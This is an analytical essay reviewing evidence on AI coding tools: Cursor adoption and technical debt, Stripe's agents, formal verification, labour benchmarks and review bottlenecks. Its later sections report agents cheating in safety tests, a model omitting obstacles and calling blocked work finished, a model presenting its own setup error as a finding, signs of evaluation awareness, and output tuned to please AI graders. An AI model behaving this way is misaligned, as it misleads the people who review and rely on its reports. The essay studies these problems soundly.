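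Standards may lower the acceptance rate at first, however. Breaking an AI policy was the most common reason maintainers gave for rejecting slop, and only 14% of those authors had disclosed their use of AI from the start. The project can still benefit, because a maintainer can apply a clear rule in seconds. To test written rules directly, researchers could repeat METR's experiment but give half of the agents the project's conventions before they start. Maintainers would then judge all the patches without knowing which agents had received the conventions.

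## Whether early gains fade as code accumulates

Most conventions that reviewers enforce exist to keep a program easy to change. If AI-written code is harder to change, a team may gain speed for a few months and then lose it as new features take longer to add. Programmers call the extra work this creates later technical debt. Early gains could also fade because developers who let AI write their code learn less and become worse at checking it.

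### Cursor in open-source projects

The most direct evidence that early gains fade comes from projects that adopted Cursor, the editor that METR's developers mostly used in the 2025 trial. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 and had at least ten stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. It identified them by a file of instructions for Cursor and dated adoption from the first change to that file. The projects had a median of three contributors and about 200 commits.

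The researchers then looked for similar projects that never visibly adopted Cursor. They estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor in a given month from its age and its activity over the previous six months, such as new stars, issues and pull requests. They matched each adopter with up to three projects that had a similar likelihood and the same main programming language, for a total of 1,380 matched projects. They predicted what each adopter would have done without Cursor, using only data from months without it, and subtracted the prediction from what happened. Some of the matched projects probably used other AI tools, so the results show what Cursor added to ordinary practice at the time.

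In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as predicted and made 55% more commits. In the second month they made 14.5% more commits. After that, neither measure showed a statistically significant gain.

After adoption, warnings about likely bugs, security weaknesses and untidy code rose 30% and code complexity rose 42%, and both increases lasted. He and colleagues measured them every month with SonarQube, a program that inspects code without executing it. Its complexity score measures how hard the code is to follow. The share of duplicated code did not change significantly.

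Most of the new warnings were minor. In a rough sample, about 60% of the increase came from poor names, leftover code such as unused variables, needless complexity and untidy style. Logic errors and security problems made up about 4%.

The findings on quality are also less certain than those on speed. When He and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other statistical methods, both showed an early gain in speed that faded. But one of them, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and so works with small groups, found changes of −10% in warnings and −4% in complexity, neither distinguishable from zero. The researchers prefer their main method because it pools more data, but they advise caution about the quality results.

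### From complex code back to slower work

He and colleagues also estimated whether worse code slows later work, by relating the lines a project added in one month to the state of its code the month before. Their estimates describe a loop:

1. Developers who adopt Cursor add about 2.8 times as many lines a month as they otherwise would.
2. The program grows, and its problems grow almost in proportion. A program with 10% more code has about 8% more warnings and 8% more complexity.
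3. Projects with Cursor also become about 9% more complex than their size and history would predict.
4. Complex code takes longer to understand and to change safely, so developers add fewer lines the next month. Doubling a program's complexity cuts the lines added by about 39%, and doubling its warnings cuts them by about 33%.
5. Unless somebody simplifies the program, the drag remains while developers go on adding code.

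He et al. report 64.5% and 50.3% for the fourth step, but those figures don't match their coefficients. The coefficient for complexity is −0.718 on a logarithmic scale, so doubling complexity multiplies the lines added by 2^−0.718, or 0.61. Leaving out the minus sign gives 1.645, which is presumably where 64.5% came from.

The loop is too weak to explain the fading on its own. If a project that normally adds 1,000 lines a month added 2,840 with Cursor, a 42% rise in complexity would bring that down to about 2,210, still more than twice the old rate. Complexity would have to rise by more than 300% to cancel the gain, which the researchers consider unlikely.

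They think many developers also tried Cursor on jobs it did well, ran into its limits and gave it up. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions, though they may edit instructions more when they are busy. If the gain faded because people stopped using Cursor, it is weak evidence about teams that keep using AI, and a better tool would give fewer people a reason to stop.

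### Agents in projects that already used AI editors

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same method to agents that open their own pull requests. Most projects started using these agents around the middle of 2025. The researchers separated 401 projects with no trace of an AI editor from 117 that had used one, such as Cursor or Copilot, before their first agent pull request. The table shows the average changes after projects started using agents.

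| Measure | No earlier AI editor | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3%, not significant |
| Lines added | +77% | −6%, not significant |
| Warnings | +18% | +19%, not significant |
| Complexity | +35% | +43% |

Projects that had not used an AI editor before more than doubled their commits in the month of adoption and were still adding clearly more lines six months later. Projects that had used one made 16 to 28% more commits in the first three months, but by the sixth month they were making about 35% fewer commits and adding 61% fewer lines than predicted.

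Projects that already used AI editors gained much less from agents, perhaps because they had already made the easy gains. But they were also busier and more popular, with a median of 423 stars against 68, and may have had stricter review. The researchers could match them with only 73 comparison projects. The complexity of the projects that already used AI editors was unusually high two months before their first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the difference.

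The other group is better evidence on whether gains fade. Its projects became 35% more complex but still kept their gains for six months. By the Cursor estimates, that much extra complexity would cut the lines added by about 19%, a loss that would be easy to miss alongside a 77% gain. Technical debt may therefore already be slowing these projects.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits the same projects by whether they contained stored instructions for AI tools. Among projects with no earlier AI editor, complexity rose 53% in those without instructions and 27% in those with them, while warnings rose 24% and 14%, respectively. If instructions caused the difference, writing down a team's conventions would be an easy way to limit technical debt, even though instruction files have not made agents' code more correct in tests. But the gap in complexity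 is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. More careful teams may also be more likely to write instructions, and some teams wrote them only after the agents arrived.

Six months is a short time for technical debt to build up. A longer study by He and colleagues followed developers for 28 months at the company that set out to double its output. Their output was still growing at the end and the rate of reverts stayed flat, although the company's code had grown from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines. But most developers had used AI heavily for less than a year, and nobody measured how complex the code had become.

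That company's developers also gained far more in new repositories than in old ones. In *Vibe Coding*, a review of the wider evidence, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjecture that this pattern is general, with real gains on new code that shrink or reverse on mature code. If so, gains would fade as today's new projects age, even if AI-written code were no worse than human-written code. They know of no study designed to test the conjecture. Agarwal and colleagues' results don't fit it neatly, since the projects that gained from agents were slightly older than those that did not, though they were also smaller.

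### Does the next developer pay for it?

Warnings and complexity scores only predict that later changes will take longer. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) measured the time directly in an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned the resulting programs to new participants, who extended them without AI.

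In the first phase, the median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. The second group of developers showed no detectable difference in completion time or code quality, whether or not their predecessor had used AI.

This is good evidence that AI-assisted code isn't inherently much harder to change. But Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, mostly before coding agents. Each program contained one feature by one participant, so technical debt from months of rapid growth couldn't appear. The Cursor estimates suggest that the amount of code matters most, since problems there grew mainly because the code did. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the quality score the study used alongside completion time.

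### More activity and more failures inside firms

*The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses much larger but less controlled data from Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The data cover 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

| Activity | Change | Quality | Change |
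|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished per developer | +34% | Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Epics finished per developer | +66% | Bugs per pull request | +29% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16% | Incidents per month | +58% |
| Deployments per week (a tenth of the data) | −12% | Incidents per pull request | +243% |

The activity figures count work that developers completed, some of which may not have lasted. The ratio of deleted to added lines rose to 9.6 times its earlier level. Developers may have been replacing AI-written code that proved inadequate, or deleting old code that nobody previously had time to fix. Faros can't tell which from its data.

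The rise in incidents per pull request is hard to reconcile with the other figures. If monthly incidents rose 58% and each developer merged 16% more pull requests, incidents per pull request should have risen by only about 36%. The figures may cover different sets of teams, and for a team that starts with almost no incidents, a few more can be a very large percentage increase. The bug figures are consistent with each other and more believable.

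They still don't show that AI caused the bugs. Teams usually use AI most in their most recent quarters, so a rise in reported bugs from better tracking or more customers would look like an effect of AI. Chen and Stratton, who did have comparison firms, found no significant change in bug reports per developer.

DORA's surveys also link AI to less reliable software. According to TechTarget, the 2025 survey no longer linked AI use to slower delivery, but still linked it to less stable releases, meaning more changes that fail and need repair. Harvey (2025), who leads DORA, summarises the finding in *DORA 2025* as higher throughput, often with less stability. Harvey expects stability to recover later, as it tends to once a technology matures.

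DORA and Faros disagree about whether good engineering practices protect firms from a decline in quality. DORA concludes that they offer some protection, because AI amplifies a firm's existing strengths and weaknesses. Faros found the same decline at firms with strong practices and argues that surveys miss problems until long after they start. Faros has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells an alternative to surveys.

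The 2025 survey is also a poor guide to agents, because 61% of developers had never used one. Google has decided to stop running the annual survey (Coelho, 2026, *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*), so a later edition is unlikely to settle the matter.

DORA released its most recent report, on the return on investment from AI, in May 2026. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) describes productivity dipping for the first one to three months and then rising, the reverse of the Cursor pattern. Lines of code jump as soon as people try a new tool, but a firm's productivity also reflects the time its staff spend learning the tool and changing how they work. Volunteers can also drop a frustrating tool more easily than employees, so a firm is more likely to get past the dip.

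### Learning less from code that AI wrote

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. Each had to build two small features with Trio. Half had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the answer for them. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

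The engineers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and the gap was widest on debugging questions. Among the engineers with AI, those who had the assistant do the coding or debugging averaged under 40%, while those who asked it for explanations or asked it only conceptual questions averaged at least 65%. These groups were small, so the comparison is only suggestive, and the more curious engineers may have learned more however they used the assistant.

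Much of a reviewer's job is finding what is wrong with code. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, people who had already worked on the code did most of the reviewing, and they had presumably learned much of what they knew by writing it. If new developers mostly delegate, fewer of them will be able to take over reviewing in a few years, which would tighten the human bottleneck at review as the volume of code grows. Some developers may already feel this. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that respondents to a survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, said AI had moved the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding code and maintenance.

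The trial is a weak basis for predicting that far ahead. It covered a single session, and the researchers tested how much people learned about something new, not how much experienced developers forget or how well they review a colleague's code. The engineers who asked questions kept most of the benefit of practice while still using AI. If that pattern holds up, a firm could protect learning without giving up much. And if AI reviewers keep improving at finding bugs, human reviewers may need this skill less often.

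### Can newer models clean up old code?

The Cursor data end in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Newer models might repair the debt that older ones left, which would make it temporary. Much of the extra debt in the Cursor projects looks suitable for such repair, since agents can rename variables and delete unused code in bulk. Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic show that models can make repairs at scale. Spotify has turned to automated maintenance, among other measures, after its monthly merged changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

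Complexity may also matter less than it used to. Complexity scores measure how hard code is for a person to follow, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may not suit code that AI writes and machines can check.

So far, though, there is little evidence that AI removes more technical debt than it creates. *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, a study of AI-written code in real projects, found that AI assistants fix existing problems but introduce more correctness and security faults than they remove. Those are the faults that matter most to users. The study came out in March 2026, so it mostly reflects older models.

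Cleaning up code also creates pull requests. If an agent merges the invoicing firm's separate functions for receipts and reminders, someone has to make sure that receipts still go out correctly. That takes minutes with thorough automated tests, but without them even a repair that is easy to make adds to the review queue, and a busy team may put it off to work on features customers have asked for.

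Several kinds of data could settle the question:

- **The age of deleted lines.** Faros suggests checking when developers wrote the code they later removed. If most of it was a few weeks old, they were redoing recent work, and if it was years old, they were clearing out old code.
- **Later adopters.** If newer models clean up after themselves, complexity should rise less in projects that first used agents in 2026 than in those that started in 2025, and should eventually fall in both.
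- **Replayed history.** *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) sets out a design in which agents redo a project's past commits. The researchers then compare how fast debt grows from one release to the next in the human and AI versions. Because both versions implement the same changes, a larger volume of features can't explain a difference.
- **A fixed model on old and new code.** Output can keep rising while code gets worse, because each new model makes up for the decline. To separate the two, researchers could take a program as it stood before agents arrived and as it stands a year later, give one model equally difficult tasks in both, and compare its success rate and cost. Running the same test with human developers, as Borg and colleagues did, would show whether the people who answer for the code can still change it.

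## Software work with fewer human steps

Better models help a firm most if they also cut the time people spend on each change. Stripe, a payments company, has done this for some of its work. An engineer there can type one message in Slack, a workplace chat program, and come back to a finished change that has passed its tests.

### One-message pull requests at Stripe

*Minions*, a two-part account by Stripe engineer Alistair Gray, describes the company's autonomous coding agents. By early 2026 Stripe was merging more than 1,300 of their pull requests a week, all written entirely by the agents and reviewed by people. Stripe has hundreds of millions of lines of code, much of which relies on in-house libraries that models don't know. In METR's early 2025 study, developers were slower with AI on codebases that were also old and large, though far smaller than Stripe's.

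Engineers usually start an agent from the Slack thread where they are discussing a change, and the agent can read the thread and anything linked in it. They can also start one from a ticket. When Stripe's systems detect a test that passes on some runs and fails on others, they file a ticket with a button that starts an agent to fix it. Gray says agents are particularly helpful to engineers on call, who have many small issues to resolve. People still choose the tasks, and most of those he describes are small, so the weekly count is weak evidence of how well agents would handle harder changes.

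The second part of Stripe's *Minions* explains what happens after the message:

1. The agent gets its own machine, ready within ten seconds, with a copy of the code but no access to customer data or live services. Nobody has to approve its actions one by one, because a mistake can damage only that machine.
2. A fixed program alternates between the agent and ordinary code. The agent decides how to write the change. Ordinary code runs the style checks and submits the work, so the agent can't skip those steps.
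3. Stripe's systems run the relevant tests from a stock of more than three million and apply any automatic fixes.
4. If a test still fails, the agent gets one more try. After the second round of tests, the work goes back to the engineer.
5. The engineer reads the result, then either gives the agent further instructions or opens the pull request and asks another engineer to review it.

Two people therefore look at each change, but people no longer do most of the work between the message and the first reading. If a reviewer spent 20 minutes on each of the week's 1,300 pull requests, the reviews would take 433 hours, or the full working time of 11 people. According to Houck, developers would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review. At that rate, it would take 155 engineers to do these reviews. Stripe counts developer attention among its most constrained resources.

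Much of the agents' usefulness comes from isolated machines and tests that Stripe originally built for its human engineers. A firm with few tests could buy the same model and still need someone to check by hand whether each change worked. Gray doesn't report how often engineers throw an agent's work away, how long reviews take, or what share of Stripe's pull requests the agents produce, so his account can't show whether the company finishes more software. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Stripe engineering manager who says the agents increasingly produce changes "end-to-end", but this doesn't include approving them.

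### What a proof can replace

Stripe can let an agent work unattended because tests catch many of its mistakes. But a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A machine-checked proof can cover every input.

To get such a proof for the invoicing firm's reminders, someone first states a property in a formal language, for example that no customer receives a reminder for a fully paid bill. A person or a model then writes the proof, a chain of logical steps from the program's code to that property. A proof checker, an ordinary program with no AI in it, accepts the proof only if every step follows from what came before. The reviewer has to read the property and trust the checker, but doesn't have to read the proof or search the code for violations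 of that property. The method works well for unreliable authors because the checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it.

Few firms used machine-checkable proofs of their software because writing them took experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in October 2026, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found. One set of proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, which follow an open processor design, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proofs don't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once.

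Security properties are a convenient place to start because almost nobody wants a program that crashes with memory errors, so one decision about what to prove can apply to many libraries. Payment reminder software has no such standard property. The firm could prove that nobody with a fully paid bill gets a reminder, and a customer could still complain that reminders should have stopped once half was paid. A program that never sends reminders also satisfies that property, so somebody has to notice that the firm must also prove that late payers get one. A model can suggest properties, but the checker can't verify that they match what the customer wanted.

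Proofs also don't address much of what reviewers object to. METR's maintainers rejected working patches partly because the code was verbose or broke the project's conventions, and a proof that the code works would not have changed their minds. Proofs can replace the reviewer's search for a particular class of fault, the part of review where a tired reader is most likely to miss something.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

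Models have improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues for METR, 2026) estimates that the length of tasks models complete with 50% success is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On the coding and optimisation tasks tested, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

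In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The task lengths were much less certain, since a plausible systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Ordinary work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. By that comparison, a model with an extrapolated length of 33 hours would manage a one-hour task inside OpenAI. Naam reconstructed the benchmark figures from a general capability index, so part of the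 gap may come from the conversion, but probably not all of it.

METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models heavily by trial and error on problems that can be scored automatically, and research ideas cannot be scored that way. Models are still improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower base.

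The evidence from inside an AI company is more favourable to the models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually close access to the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because of AI, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check the finding about bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The doubling alone doesn't rule out a human bottleneck, since Amdahl's law gives exactly that figure if AI makes half of the work instant and leaves the other half to people.

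### Are the faults fading?

The Remote Labor Index measures whether an agent can finish a whole job to a paying client's standard without a person stepping in. It contains 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total according to The Decoder, in areas such as graphic design, architecture, video and web apps. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

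Most of these projects aren't software, but they show when delegating to an agent saves time. Suppose a job takes a professional ten hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one, and the professional must do the whole job if the attempt fails. Trying the agent first then takes an average of 10.75 hours at a success rate of 2.5%, 9.4 hours at 15.8%, and 6.9 hours at 41.3%. In this example, the agent saves time only if it succeeds on more than 10% of jobs.

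Epoch AI has run a similar test on its own work. In February 2026, it gave agents three tasks from one researcher's job, and the agents failed all three. By October, it had collected 11 tasks and judged six models by the standard it expects of employees, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work had an employee submitted it.

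Some of the faults were failures of judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented the blanks as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's plainer style. But it had become good enough at basic charts that Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

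Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which matters for code review because many organisations already rely on agents to review agent-written code.

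The table compares successive models on tests of this kind, including two from OpenAI's November launch.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, Anthropic | 15.8% (Fable 5) | 41.3% (Fable 5.2) |
| Epoch's work standard, Anthropic | 65% (Fable 5.1) | 82% (Fable 5.2) |
| Epoch's work standard, OpenAI | 65% (GPT-6 Astra) | 65% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Improper actions in simulated office work, OpenAI | more (GPT-6 Astra) | fewer (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
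| Mentioning obstacles, two OpenAI tests | more often (GPT-6 Astra) | less often (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in a few weeks and OpenAI's gained none. The two newest models scored about the same on Epoch's general capability index, so a firm couldn't have predicted that gap from benchmark scores. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's roundup of early reactions, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted, a weakness Mowshowitz had thought was in the past. OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged at the launch that the company still had work to do to make its models nice to work with.

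Judgement is therefore improving quickly on average, but a new model can have worse judgement than the last. The remaining faults may also be harder to spot. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 nearly as good as most human experts at most computer work, and finds that its weaknesses are no longer simple errors. A reviewer can quickly catch an invented function name, but has to understand the experiment to see that the blanks were a mistake in its setup.

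### Why gains may arrive in jumps

Steady improvement in models does not necessarily produce steady savings. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, using the output of each in the next, so that the person checks only the final result. The paper calls this a chain.

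Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps, the scientist checks only the draft. Including the data-fetching step in the chain adds no checking but lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. A firm may still give AI a step that a person does better, because having the person do it would break the chain and add a check.

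Suppose the invoicing firm's reminder feature takes three steps: writing the code, fitting it to the project's conventions, and writing the tests and description. An agent gets the first and last steps right 90% of the time. Asking the agent and checking its work takes a developer 15 minutes, and the developer repeats this until the result is right, so each of these steps takes 15/0.9, or 16.7, minutes on average. The developer can do the middle step by hand in 30 minutes.

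The table gives the developer's average time in minutes under each arrangement, as the agent gets better at the middle step.

| Agent's success rate on the middle step | Middle step by hand | Agent does it, with its own check | One chain, one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63 | 183 | 185 |
| 25% | 63 | 93 | 74 |
| 50% | 63 | 63 | 37 |
| 75% | 63 | 53 | 25 |
| 90% | 63 | 50 | 21 |

Raising the agent's success rate on the middle step from 10% to 25% saves no time, because doing that step by hand is still fastest. Raising it to 50% cuts the total from 63 minutes to 37. An agent that is right half the time is no faster than the developer on the middle step alone, but using it saves 26 minutes because it removes the handovers before and after that step. The chain becomes faster than doing the middle step by hand at a success rate of 29%, and the total time falls quickly from there. Since models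 arrive as separate releases, a firm could see no benefit from one release and a large benefit from the next.

This could help reconcile two findings that seem contradictory. Hua found hardly any effect from ordinary model upgrades, but commits by early Claude Code users rose sharply after Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 may have crossed a threshold that the ordinary upgrades did not, though nobody has tested this explanation.

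Demirer, Horton and their co-authors tested some of the model's predictions on occupational data, combined with records of how people used Claude. The steps that AI performed did tend to be next to each other, and people used AI for less of a job when the steps that suited it were scattered. But a GPT model supplied the order of the steps, and people who already have an AI tool open for one step may simply keep using it for the next.

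The example's weakest assumption is that a long chain takes no longer to check than a short one. If the single check took 30 minutes because there was more to read, the chain would be the best arrangement only above a success rate of about 66%. The example also assumes that the check finds every fault, including faults in steps that nobody watched.

### Cheating and missing reports

A check at the end of a chain relies partly on the agent's account of what it did. Agents don't always give an honest one. The security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It shows how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

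| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates come from safety tests and may be quite different on ordinary work, but they still show how much the value of review depends on the model. If a review takes 20 minutes and always catches cheating, reviewers would spend about 42 hours per case caught at the lowest rate in the table and about half an hour at the highest. Review at the lowest rate might still be worthwhile for a payments company, and it also catches honest mistakes. It probably isn't worthwhile for an internal tool that three people use.

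The model that cheated least has a different problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. At the invoicing firm, an agent that couldn't open the list of customers in dispute might write code that sends reminders to everybody, and describe the feature as finished. No particular line would look wrong to the reviewer. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex reduce these omissions substantially, so this may be one of the easier faults to fix.

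Low rates in tests also call for some caution. According to OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than before of knowing it was being evaluated. A model that behaves better in tests would look more trustworthy than it is. Mowshowitz also finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly, which would be a reason to keep some human reviewers.

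### People or trust?

If a model's code were always right and its reports always complete, nobody would need to read its pull requests to find faults, and the two readings at Stripe would be mostly unnecessary. The bottleneck at review therefore depends largely on how far people can trust models. Review is also where the human step has shrunk most, and the trust has come mainly from things outside the model, such as Stripe's three million tests and isolated machines, or a proof checker that applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof.

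Even with that model, someone would have to say which bills deserve a reminder, and someone would have to answer to the customer who got one by mistake. Both tasks depend on what people want and whom they hold responsible.

Establishing trust in a model also takes people's time. If a firm reads 3,000 of a model's pull requests carefully and finds no serious fault, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, a serious fault rate above about 1 in 1,000. Stripe's agents produce that many pull requests in a little over two weeks. A firm that merges 20 a week would need almost three years, and would have to start again with each new model. In the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, the smaller firm would have read about 440 pull requests, enough to rule out only a rate above roughly 1 in 150.
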